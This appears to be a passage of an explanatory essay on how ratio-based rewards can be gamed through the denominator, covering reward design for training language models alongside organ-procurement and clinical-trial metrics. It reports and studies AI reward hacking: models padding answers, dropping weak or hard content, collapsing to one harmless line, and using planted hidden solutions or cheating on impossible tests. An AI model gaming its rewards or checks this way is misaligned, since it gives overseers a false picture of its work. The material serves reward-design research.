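Suppose supported claims per answer fall from 12 to 9 while total claims fall from 20 to 10. Precision rises from 0.60 to 0.90, so its logarithm rises by 0.405. The numerator contributed −0.288 and the denominator +0.693. All of the improvement came from making fewer claims, and each answer now has a quarter fewer supported claims.

The split doesn't show whether a smaller denominator is bad. If the model had deleted its eight errors and kept all 12 supported claims, the denominator would again account for the whole improvement, but the answer would be shorter and better. The split also doesn't detect filler. If the model adds 20 safe but irrelevant facts, 32 of its 40 claims are supported, and the numerator makes the larger contribution.

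Whether a shorter answer is worse can depend on what its users need. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model rewarded only for its final True or False label. Its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, which the researchers call reward hacking. That description is fair if moderators need the explanations, but if they use only the label, the model may just have stopped writing unused text.

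### Editing finished answers

A developer can test a reward before training by editing finished answers in ways that change the denominator, such as appending filler, splitting steps or deleting weak claims. If the reward rises but independent readers do not find the answers better, the model can learn to exploit the same weakness during training.

Some edits that test the reward are easy to make. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) rewards a model for using fewer reasoning steps and counts steps by the blank lines between paragraphs, so deleting the blank lines lowers the count without changing a word. *Chart-RVR* (2025) rewarded longer reasoning, and its models sometimes filled the extra length with newlines. Appending newlines to a few answers would have revealed that weakness before training.

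Using a language model to edit an answer can give misleading results, because the model also changes other things. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this in *RATE* by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asking a model to change only the opening letter. The model also fixed the typos, and one review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as if the opening vowel had lowered the reward. Rewriting that version to start with a vowel again left the reward at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

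This method works if the rewriter makes the same side changes in both directions and their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the intended edit. On real reward models, it gave a much smaller estimate of the effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers.

### Reading a filler curve

Adding filler a little at a time gives a curve of reward against filler. If an answer has N supported claims out of D, and a share q of the added claims is supported, then after k additions its precision is

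(N + qk)/(D + k)

The curve starts with a slope of (q − N/D)/D and levels off at q. For an answer with 12 supported claims out of 20, fully supported filler raises precision from 0.60 to 0.73 after ten additions, 0.80 after 20 and 0.87 after 40. Other rewards give other shapes:

- A straight upward line means the reward adds up credit, with no divisor or a fixed one.
- A falling curve means filler costs more than it earns. The model may then gain by cutting, so the developer should repeat the test by removing text.
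- A curve that rises and then falls means something else, such as a penalty for irrelevance, eventually outweighs the filler. The peak is a rough guide to how much filler training would add.

The developer should plot readers' ratings against the same amounts of filler, since added text that readers value is not filler. It should also compare the slope of reward against filler with the spread of rewards among the model's own answers to a question, because GRPO magnifies small gains when that spread is narrow.

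A reward can pass these tests and still fail in training. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) made mathematics solutions wordier without changing the reasoning, and the average scores from two process reward models fell by only 0.01 and 0.03. They then trained a small model against the first reward model. Within 100 steps, the small model's reward reached 1.0 and its accuracy fell to zero, with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." as its entire answer.

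The reward was the score of the worst step, so a solution with only one harmless step could earn a high reward. The edits had reworded, lengthened, trimmed and reordered solutions, but none had removed the steps needed to solve the problem.

Editing is also useful after training. With a reward model from the other family, training raised the average reward on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641. Tiwari and colleagues had another model rephrase the trained model's answers without changing the mathematics, and the average fell to 0.472. They conclude that 43% of the gain came from style. The rest may not reflect better mathematics either, since accuracy on the training problems never rose above about 4%. They did not rephrase the original model's answers for comparison, so the rephrasing itself could have caused some of the drop.

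### Choosing a judge of quality

If padding raises the judge's quality score along with the reward, the test will miss the problem. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) padded one of two competing answers with fluent, redundant text. With the baseline judging method, 30% to 55% of the language-model judges' explanations echoed this cue. The most robust method tested reduced that to 15% to 26%.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, offer a way to check a judge. They made 100 pairs of answers for each of five features, including length and vagueness, and asked three people to judge each pair. The reward models and language-model judges disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The language-model judges disagreed most on length and vagueness. A good judge should favor the longer version as often as people do, even if that isn't half the time.

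A judge's preference is more convincing when it goes against the judge's likely bias. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, report length together with two measures of quality. Ordinary reinforcement learning lengthened Llama-2-7B's answers from 148 tokens to 346, and 55.4% of the time GPT-4o preferred them to the original model's answers. A version trained with a detector for exploitative answers averaged 168 tokens and was preferred 65.4% of the time. Its answers also overlapped more with reference texts. A bias toward length would have favored the 346-token answers, so it can't explain the result.

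### Rescoring with the old divisor

To rescore with a frozen divisor, a developer samples several answers to each prompt before training and records their average denominator, D. After training, the developer divides the new numerator, N, by the old D. The table applies this to an answer that had 12 supported claims out of 20.

| Answer after training | Precision | Supported claims / original 20 |
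|---|---|---|
| Unchanged: 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Many claims dropped: 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Only errors deleted: 12 of 12 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Six errors corrected: 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Twenty safe facts added: 32 of 40 | 0.80 | 1.60 |

The frozen score distinguishes the answer that lost good claims from the one that corrected its errors, although both have a precision of 0.90. It gives no credit for deleting errors, so it undervalues a shorter, better answer. It also greatly overvalues filler unless the developer removes irrelevant claims first.

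*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* comes close to this test because it rescales rewards and lengths using a reference model's answers. However, it estimates the effect of length from the trained model. A fully frozen version would estimate that effect from the reference answers too.

Rescoring can't detect a divisor in the training loss, such as GRPO's, because the recorded reward was never divided. That requires another training run.

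### Retraining with one divisor changed

The new run should start from the same model and use the same data, with only one divisor changed. Dr. GRPO does not meet this standard because it removes two divisors.

*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) changed only the division by the spread of rewards, in training that also penalized length. With the division, answers shortened rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply. The paper explains this with a case where all answers to a question are right and the penalty spreads their rewards evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the shortest answer has an advantage of

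(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3

The penalty strength, α, cancels out. A developer who halved the penalty would get the same push toward short answers.

*HAPO* (2025) may have run into this problem. Adding a length reward with a weight of 0.1 cut the average answer from 5,674 tokens to 3,934, and raising the weight to 1 left it at 3,937. The researchers suspect GRPO's normalization is the cause, but they did not test this.

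Retraining with a new divisor has its own confounder, because the divisor also changes the size of the updates. Each version therefore needs to be tuned separately, and it also takes several runs of each to rule out chance.

### Using thresholds and caps

Economists studying British medical practices compared practices that could gain from excepting a patient with practices that could not. A reward with a cap allows a similar comparison. Suppose a reward counts supported claims only up to 20. The model can gain by adding claims on prompts where its answers had 12 before training, but not where they had 30. If claims increase only on prompts of the first kind, the reward probably caused the increase.

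The developer should group prompts by the answers the model gives before training, and measure the starting counts on a second sample of those answers. Otherwise, answers that were short by chance will seem to have grown.

Thresholds can also make answers bunch just above them. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a reward for writing at least three lines of reasoning. The trained model wrote 6.13 lines on average, and right answers had more lines than wrong ones (6.47 versus 5.51), with a larger share containing arithmetic. This is evidence against simple padding with empty lines. But the check did not include a model trained without the threshold, and at least a tenth of answers had three lines or fewer. Counting the answers with two, three and four lines would be a better test of bunching.

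Comparing behavior below and above a cap is less informative for a model than for doctors. Each practice made its own choices, but one model answers every prompt, so a habit it learns below the cap can spread to prompts above it. Finding no difference therefore doesn't rule out gaming. A difference doesn't prove gaming either, because useful claims would also increase where they raised the reward more. A developer can avoid the spread between prompts by randomly assigning different caps to separate training runs.

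### A proposed experiment for preference optimization

This proposed experiment would measure what dividing by length does over many rounds of preference optimization. For each answer, s is the sum over its tokens of the log-ratio of the policy's probability to a frozen reference model's, and L is the answer's length in tokens. C is the average length of the starting model's answers.

| Arm | Implied reward |
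|---|---|
| Summed | b·s |
| Per-token | β·s/L |
| Constant | β·s/C |
| Priced length | β·s/C + λL |

The constant arm uses the same formula as the summed arm, with b = β/C. It is meant to match the per-token arm's average strength, so that the two arms differ mainly in whether the divisor varies with length. The summed arm uses whatever b works best.

The length penalty's weight, λ, has a plus sign because DPO solves for the reward that the policy implies, and if the policy should maximize r − λL, that adds λL to the reward. When the chosen answer is longer, this term accounts for part of the preference, so training raises the answer's probability less. The experiment should try several values of λ, since *HMPO* (2026) warns that a naive length penalty can produce short, wrong answers.

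Each arm would train under three conditions:

- One round on 3,000 pairs written by the starting model.
- Five rounds on 600 new pairs each, with an outside judge choosing the better answer.
- Five rounds on 600 new pairs each, with the outside judge choosing in the first round and the arm's own reward choosing after that.

A fifth arm, SimPO, would make padding easier because it has no reference model.

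After each round, the researchers would measure the lengths of good and bad answers separately, tokens per word, and the share of tokens to which the starting model assigns high probability. They would also count refusals, as well as relevant, irrelevant and unsupported claims. People who did not know which arm an answer came from would compare answers of similar length.

Four of the six levers on a ratio make a prediction about the per-token arm relative to the constant arm:

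| Lever | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out hard cases | When the arm's own reward chooses, relevant supported claims fall as the model avoids difficult text | Relevant supported claims hold steady |
| Add easy ones | When the arm's own reward chooses, predictable text builds up each round | Predictable text does not increase more than in the constant arm |
| Redraw the unit | Tokens per word change while the wording barely does | Tokens per word stay the same |
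| Spread a penalty | Over repeated rounds, bad answers lengthen more than good ones | Bad answers keep their length or shrink |

The other two levers should have no effect, because the reference model that supplies the expected result stays frozen and the researchers fix the prompts and the token limit. All four effects should be weaker in the one-round condition, where the model can't change the pairs. In the arm with the length penalty, a higher penalty should shorten answers, and accuracy should hold until the model starts cutting necessary text. If answer length doesn't change with the penalty, the penalty isn't working as intended.

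*REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) implies a competing prediction, that bad answers should get shorter. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that a model becomes less uncertain per token as a coherent answer gets longer, and they show this trend in two base models. Training with length normalization lowers the average log-probability of rejected answers, and they argue that a model can achieve this by ending bad answers early.

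### Parts of the experiment that exist

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) offers a statistical method to follow. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model eight times with length-normalized DPO, plus a term that kept chosen answers probable. Yuan registered the analysis in advance and treated accuracy as preserved only if the 90% confidence interval for its change lay within 5 points of zero. The proposed experiment needs the same kind of limit, because a nonsignificant difference does not refute a prediction.

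Accuracy fell by 0.55 points at extracting details from financial filings, which met Yuan's standard. It fell by 3.52 points at writing tool calls, which did not meet the standard, and by 30 points at sorting requests into categories. More than 96% of the growing gap between chosen and rejected answers came from making the rejected ones less probable. If that also holds without the added term, most of the effect of dividing by length should appear in bad answers. But the study had no arm without the division, so its results can't show whether the division caused any of the losses.

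Yuan also found that strict matching made a harmless change of format look like a collapse in accuracy. Partway through training, strict matching put accuracy on the extraction task at 61.6%, but accepting "1" for "Item 1" raised it to 98.8%.

Two other studies have run some of the arms for a single round. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* compared DPO with a version that divides by length and adds a regularizer. On OLMo-7B, the new version raised the ordinary win rate from 8.1% to 11.8%, but the length-adjusted rate only from 9.0% to 9.9%. On Llama-3.1-8B, both rates rose by a little over 3 points. In the same paper, dividing by length without the regularizer did worse than using both.

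*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports ordinary win rates without the division. On Mistral-7B, SimPO's ordinary win rate was 7.7 points above its length-adjusted rate, while DPO's was 2.3 points below. This suggests that SimPO relies more on the division.

### Test environments for reward hacking

Recent test environments make some kinds of gaming easy to detect by planting opportunities for it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added files to text games. The files contained hidden solutions, exploitable bugs or an opponent's instructions, and a program recorded whenever an agent used one. Across 12 models, agents used them in an average of 17.2% of runs. In separate tests, forbidding their use reduced the rate but did not eliminate it.

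None of the planted shortcuts involves a denominator, but the method could include one that does. For example, a game could score an agent on the fraction of attempted puzzles it solves and let it remove puzzles from the count. The program would then record every solvable puzzle the agent removed.

Roth and colleagues also report each agent's win rate in games where it did not hack. The agent controls the denominator of this rate, because hacking a game excludes it from the count. Agents generally hacked more on harder tasks, so excluding hacked games may inflate the win rates of the agents that hack most.

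Another approach is to give the model tasks it cannot pass honestly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) used programming tasks from ImpossibleBench, whose tests are deliberately wrong, so a model can pass only by cheating. Of the 103 attempts in the study, 42 ended in a successful hack. To test a model rewarded for factual precision, a developer could ask it about invented people. No evidence could support specific claims about them, so nearly every claim that counted as supported would be filler.

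*RH-Detect* (2026) collects 92,761 examples from eleven datasets to test whether language models can recognize reward hacking. Denominator control may be hard to recognize from a single example, because an answer with nine supported claims out of ten looks good to anyone who doesn't know that the model used to give 12.

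## Fixing, pricing or moving the denominator

When the scored party can change the denominator, the most direct remedy is to have someone else count it. American health officials have done this for organ donation.

### Taking the count from death certificates

Organ procurement organizations are the nonprofits that find deceased donors in the United States and get their organs to transplant hospitals. The government used to judge them partly on donors as a share of "eligible deaths", a count the organizations reported themselves. An organization with 70 donors and 100 eligible deaths would score 70%. If it reclassified ten of the non-donors as ineligible, it would score 70/90, or 78%.

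In *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Organ Procurement Organizations Conditions for Coverage* (2020), the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) took the divisor from death certificates instead. The divisor is the number of people aged 75 or under who died as hospital inpatients in an organization's territory from heart disease, a stroke or an external cause such as an overdose or a gunshot. The donation rate divides donors by this count of potential donors, and the transplantation rate divides transplanted organs by it. The organizations don't write the certificates, so they can't shrink the divisor by relabeling a death.

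The change also helped with a second ratio, organs per donor. Critics quoted by CMS complained that judging organizations on this ratio led them to overlook older people with only one usable organ. A 72-year-old who can give only a liver may save a life but lowers the average. The same donor adds one to the numerator of both new rates.

Death certificates contain many mistakes, and several commenters cited studies with error rates of 30% to 60%. CMS replied that it knew of no evidence that errors were more common in some territories than in others, and that hospital records would have the same problem. That is a good answer for a ranking, because if mistakes inflate every territory's count by 40%, every rate falls in the same proportion and the order doesn't change.

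Errors that affect only some territories do change the order, and such errors have occurred. Alabama's electronic system misreported inpatient deaths for a time. In Connecticut, CMS's draft figures apparently counted the same 812 potential donors in two territories. Snyder, Musgrove and colleagues (2020), in *The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services' proposed metrics for recertification*, removed the duplicates from one territory, and its donation rate rose from 2.34 to 3.34 per 100 potential donors, enough to change a fail to a pass. CMS later confirmed that it had double-counted in several places. An outside count protects against gaming, but it makes the organizations depend on someone else's accuracy.

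### Who would have failed

Snyder and colleagues tested the proposed standards on data from 2016 and 2017. An organization failed a standard if its 2017 rate was significantly below the 75th percentile of the 2016 rates. Of the 58 organizations, 31 (53%) failed the donation standard, 36 (62%) failed the transplantation standard, and 37 (64%) failed at least one.

These figures don't apply exactly to the final rule, which changed the divisor. The proposal counted all inpatient deaths up to age 75 except those from causes that rule out donation, while the final rule counts only deaths from listed causes. By CMS's calculation, this reduced the number of potential donors for 2017 from about 272,000 to 101,000.

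The significance test made the standard easier for small organizations to meet. New Mexico's organization passed with 3.29 donors per 100 potential donors, while the largest organization, OneLegacy in California, failed with 3.42. New Mexico's had only 1,641 potential donors, so its rate was too uncertain to count as significantly below the cutoff of 4.11.

Adjusting for age, race and Hispanic ethnicity changed the result for eight organizations on donation and five on transplantation. Snyder and colleagues give an example of how the mix of deaths can reverse a comparison:

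| Donors per 100 potential donors | Hispanic | Not Hispanic | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization A | 6.01 | 5.20 | 5.44 |
| Organization B | 6.54 | 5.25 | 5.33 |

B did better in both groups but worse overall because a smaller share of its potential donors were Hispanic. The gaps are tiny, and B's Hispanic rate is based on only seven donors, so the example is more useful for illustrating the arithmetic than for comparing the organizations.

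CMS adjusted the transplantation rate for age, because older donors provide fewer usable organs, but refused to adjust either rate for race. It argued that low donation rates in some groups may reflect how organizations have treated those families, in which case adjustment would excuse poor work. Snyder and colleagues point out that an organization can't choose who dies in its territory. But its success with each group is partly its own doing, and a standard adjustment can't separate that from the effect of the population's makeup. Rodrigue, Fitzpatrick and McKown (2026), in *Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services Performance Metrics and the Disproportionate Impact*, are also concerned that closing organizations would harm minority populations most.

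### What organizations can still change

An organization that can't change the denominator can still raise the numerator. CMS deliberately counts donors over 75 in the numerator but leaves deaths in that age group out of the denominator, which rewards organizations for seeking usable organs from older people.

A law that requires CMS to count pancreases recovered for research creates another way to game the donation and transplantation rates. Under the 2020 rule, a pancreas sent to a laboratory counts as much as a transplanted heart. CMS expected little effect because there were only 579 research pancreases in 2018, compared with 31,203 transplanted organs, but those figures predate the new rates. *Organ Procurement Organizations (OPOs) Conditions for Coverage Revisions* (CMS, 2026) proposes to stop counting research pancreases in the transplantation rate and to require proof that the research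 is legitimate. The law would still require CMS to count them in the donation rate.

JD Supra's *CMS Proposes Revised Conditions for Coverage for Organ Procurement Organizations* describes three tiers. Organizations in the top quarter on both rates keep their territories, those below the median on either rate lose their certification, and the rest must compete. CMS reports that the top tier grew from 15 to 30 organizations between 2021 and 2023, while the bottom tier shrank from 24 to 10. More than a quarter can reach the "top quarter" because the cutoff comes from an earlier year and an organization misses it only if its rate is significantly lower. CMS credits its reforms for the improvement but offers no comparison group, so some of it might have happened anyway.

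The main test of the rates, their use against organizations in the lower tiers, is still to come. In March, CMS (2026) planned to publish assessments based on 2024 data that spring, issue the revised rule late in the year, and act against those organizations once the rule took effect 60 days later. In October, Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'* reported that a Florida judge had cleared the way for a federal rule aimed at poor performers. The government moved to decertify one organization, Network for Hope, in August, but it did so because of patient safety failures (Mukherjee, 2026, *HHS moves to decertify organ procurement group over patient safety failures*), so the case is not evidence about the rates.

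The industry wants different measures. AOPO's *Organ Procurement Organizations Advance Project Improving Performance Measurement and Accountability* (2026) announced that the trade association had submitted four for national endorsement: rates of referral, approach, authorization and donation. AOPO has since reported that the referral and approach rates were endorsed.

The authorization rate would be easy to game by itself, because its denominator is the number of families an organization approaches. Suppose hospitals refer 100 patients, the organization approaches 80 families, and 40 agree, for a rate of 50%. If it approaches only the 50 most promising families and 35 agree, the rate rises to 70%, but there are five fewer potential donors. This would show up in the approach rate, which would fall from 80% to 50%. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of referred patients whose families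 agreed, which falls from 40% to 35%.

### Fixing the count in advance

A count is also safe from later manipulation if researchers fix it before they see any results. In clinical trials, they commonly do this by analyzing all patients in their assigned groups, whether or not the patients took the treatment.

Suppose a trial gives a useless drug to 1,000 patients and a placebo to another 1,000, and 100 patients die in each group. In the drug group, 200 of the sickest patients stop taking the drug, and 40 of them die. Counting only those who continued gives 60 deaths among 800 patients, or 7.5%, compared with 10% on the placebo, so the drug seems to work. Counting all patients in the group they were assigned to gives 10% for both.

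Counting every patient assigned to a drug makes a useful drug look weaker than it is when some of them don't take it. If a drug halves the risk of death but half the patients never take it, the trial will show about a quarter fewer deaths. Researchers also have to find out what happened to the patients who left, because any deaths among them still belong in the numerator. The denominator is fixed only from assignment onward, so researchers can still choose whom to enroll.

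Scoring a language model over every question, including those it declines, is the same remedy. A long answer has no natural number of claims to divide by, so developers have to choose one. Amatya and colleagues use recall at K, which for an answer with S supported claims is

min(1, S/K)

They combine it with precision, S/T, where T is the number of all claims. The harmonic mean of the two is F1@K. While S is below K, it simplifies to

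F1@K = 2S/(T + K)

Once S reaches K, recall stays at 1, and the score becomes 2S/(S + T), which depends only on precision. The table shows F1@K for answers of different lengths, each with 60% precision.

| Supported claims / all claims | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6/10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 12/20 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 24/40 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 48/80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

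If precision stays constant, adding claims stops raising the score once the number of supported claims reaches K. A model can no longer get a high score with one safe claim, which scores less than 0.10 when K = 20.

K also determines how doubtful a claim can be and still help. While an answer has fewer than K supported claims, a new claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. With 12 supported claims out of 20 and K = 20, the score is 0.6, so a claim with only a 31% chance of being supported is worth adding. Once the answer has K supported claims, a new claim helps only if its chance of being supported exceeds the answer's precision, so the incentives are the same as under the plain ratio. The model can then raise its score by adding safe filler, or by cutting weak claims as long as it keeps K supported ones.

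A large K therefore encourages speculation. FactAlign, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues compared, uses F1@100 to sort its training answers into good and bad. The released FactAlign model averages about 32 supported claims out of 45 per answer, which gives a score of about 0.45. At that level, adding a claim with only a 23% chance of being supported would raise the expected score.

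No single K suits every question. With K at 20, a model needs filler to reach 20 claims if a question has only five relevant facts, and it gets no further recall credit after the first 20 if the question calls for 60. Amatya and colleagues set K at 20 for biographies and 19 for general requests, the median numbers of claims in an earlier pool of answers. They found that the choice of recall normalizer changed the results more than any of the five training methods did. If a developer kept updating K from the current model's answers, the model would control the divisor again.

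### Setting a price per token

A developer can also drop the divisor and subtract a fixed penalty, λ, for each token. A response of L tokens with reward N(L) then scores N(L) − λL, as in Dinkelbach's method, except that the developer sets λ. The best length is where the next token adds exactly λ to the reward.

Take the earlier example of a response whose value is the square root of its length. With a price, the best length is 1/(4λ²) instead of the shortest possible:

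| Price per 100 tokens | Best length | Value | Total price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 100 tokens | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2.5 points | 400 tokens | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.25 points | 1,600 tokens | 40 | 20 | 20 |

Halving the penalty per token makes the best response four times as long. Even a penalty that is 10% too high shortens it by 17%, so the developer needs a fairly good idea of what a token is worth.

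A token penalty is easier to interpret when a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the penalty is 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, another 1,000 tokens of reasoning increase the expected reward if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 2 percentage points.

A length penalty can discourage a model from trying hard questions. Suppose a model needs 5,000 tokens for a 5% chance of solving a problem. Trying earns an average reward of 0.05 but incurs a penalty of 0.10, so the model does better by giving up at once. If the developer penalizes length only in right answers, trying earns an average of 0.05 × 0.90, or 0.045, and giving up earns nothing. But then wrong answers can be any length without penalty.

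In work from 2025 and 2026, length penalties hurt performance in Li, Lou and colleagues' chat training but improved accuracy in Nohara and colleagues' best mathematics run. The two cases differed in the task, the form of the penalty and the value of an extra token.

The price in the formula may also differ from the price the model faces in training, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards. Take the price of 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, and compare two right answers that differ in length by 1,000 tokens:

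- If half the answers in the group are wrong, the spread is about 0.5, and the longer answer's advantage is lower by 0.04.
- If every answer is right, and half are 1,000 tokens longer than the rest, the spread is 0.01, and the longer answers' advantage is lower by 2.

The penalty for the same 1,000 tokens is 50 times as large on the question the model always gets right. A developer who wants the stated penalty to apply should stop dividing by the spread.

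### Padding to cover a fixed list

A fixed divisor creates a different way to game the reward when the numerator rewards adding things. Developers increasingly train models for open-ended tasks with rubrics, which list what a good answer to a given prompt should contain. A language model checks the answer against each item, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied items divided by the weight of all the items. The list exists before training, so the model being trained can't change the divisor.

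The model can keep writing until it has covered as much of the rubric as possible. Another sentence might satisfy one more item and will rarely violate one, because about 90% of the items in RubricHub, a widely used collection, require something to be present and only about 9% require something to be absent.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on RubricHub's medical prompts. With the ordinary coverage reward, its answers became nearly four times as long. In one example, the model answered a question about coughs and allergies, signed off with "Stay well!" and its name, and then repeatedly started again with more advice.

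Their own reward, FORK, adds a precision term. It works in five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence, leaving out greetings, headings and transitions.
2. A grader matches units to the rubric items they help to satisfy. Each item has one credit, which its matching units share equally, so five sentences making the same point get a fifth each.
3. The grader sets a threshold for the answer, and units with enough credit count as necessary.
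4. The grader checks whether each unit is factually correct. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct.
5. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, or a version that gives coverage somewhat more weight.

GPT-5.4 then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. Lengths appear to be in characters, since the limit was 2,000 tokens.

| Reward, medical test set | Coverage | Precision | Length | Win rate |
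|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, with two general items added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Coverage, with items added during training (OnlineRubrics) | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| FORK, equal weights | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The paper's headline comparison is a rise from 10.6% with the strongest rival coverage method to 68.0% with FORK. The plain coverage reward reached 3.1%. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, FORK won 74.1% of comparisons and plain coverage won 7.1%.

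### Why two opposed measures held

FORK's precision has a divisor that the model controls, the number of units in its answer. By itself, that would reward a model for writing one safe sentence, just as coverage alone rewards padding. Together, each makes the other's loophole expensive. Take an answer of 20 sentences, ten of them necessary and correct, that covers 6 of 18 equally weighted items:

| Change | Coverage | Precision | Simple average | Harmonic mean |
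|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Add 20 sentences, one of which covers a new item | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Keep one good sentence that covers one item | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Delete the ten bad sentences | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The coverage reward favors the padded answer, and precision alone can't distinguish the single sentence from the properly edited answer. The harmonic mean favors only the edit. A simple average would also reward cutting the answer to one sentence, because perfect precision makes up for very low coverage. When Ryu and colleagues trained with a simple average, coverage was 26.2%, compared with 32.5% for the harmonic mean. Coverage was lower, as the example suggests, but the model did not cut its answers to one sentence.

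A rival reward that only told the grader to penalize padding was far less effective. It added two items to each list, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct, and its win rate was 4.3%. Each item is all or nothing, so once an answer contains some padding, adding more doesn't lower its score further, whereas FORK's precision falls with every useless sentence.

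A reward without ratios can also work. Rewarding the model whenever a grader preferred its answer overall gave a win rate of 65.4%, close to FORK's. That comparison somewhat favors the preference reward, because its training goal resembles the test. FORK had a clearer advantage in coverage, where it was 5 points ahead. No people judged the answers in these comparisons, and FORK's were still 45% longer than the original model's.

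A model could still get around both measures. FORK counts sentences, so a model could add filler to a sentence that already earns credit without lowering precision. It couldn't hide false claims this way, because one error disqualifies the whole sentence. When Ryu and colleagues counted lines instead of sentences in a simpler version of the reward, answers grew from 4,312 to 5,775 characters and the win rate fell from 44.0% to 37.8%. This could be because larger units leave more room for filler, though the uneven way lines divide a text may also have mattered.

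The two measures also share a grader and a rubric. If the grader wrongly marks a sentence as satisfying a rubric item, coverage and precision can both rise, so neither offsets the other. The grader was weakest at judging necessity directly, with a correlation of only 0.53 with the majority verdict of three stronger models. FORK partly avoids this problem by matching sentences to rubric items first. But if the rubric omits a warning that a patient needs, FORK counts the warning as unnecessary, however accurate the grader is.

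### What each remedy leaves open

The table includes three remedies from earlier sections: Dr. GRPO's constant divisor, scoring a solution by its worst step, and a reward for relevance.

| Remedy | Lever removed | Lever left |
|---|---|---|
| Take the count from outside records | Leaving hard cases out of one's own report | Adding whatever else counts in the numerator, such as research pancreases |
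| Analyze everyone as assigned | Dropping patients after the trial starts | Choosing whom to enroll; losing track of bad outcomes |
| F1@K | Answering with one safe claim | Doubtful claims below K, safe filler above it |
| Price per token | Padding worth less than the price | Giving up on hard questions |
| Price on right answers only | Failing quickly to save tokens | Long wrong answers |
| Constant divisor in the training loss | Spreading a penalty over more tokens | Writing more wherever length itself earns reward |
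| Worst step's score | Splitting steps or adding safe ones | Leaving out steps |
| Relevance reward | Drifting to an easier subject | Filler on the right subject, if the reward for relevance is small |
| Fixed rubric total | Shrinking the list | Padding to cover every item |
| Coverage combined with precision | Padding with separate sentences; cutting to one safe sentence | Filler inside useful sentences; errors by the shared grader |
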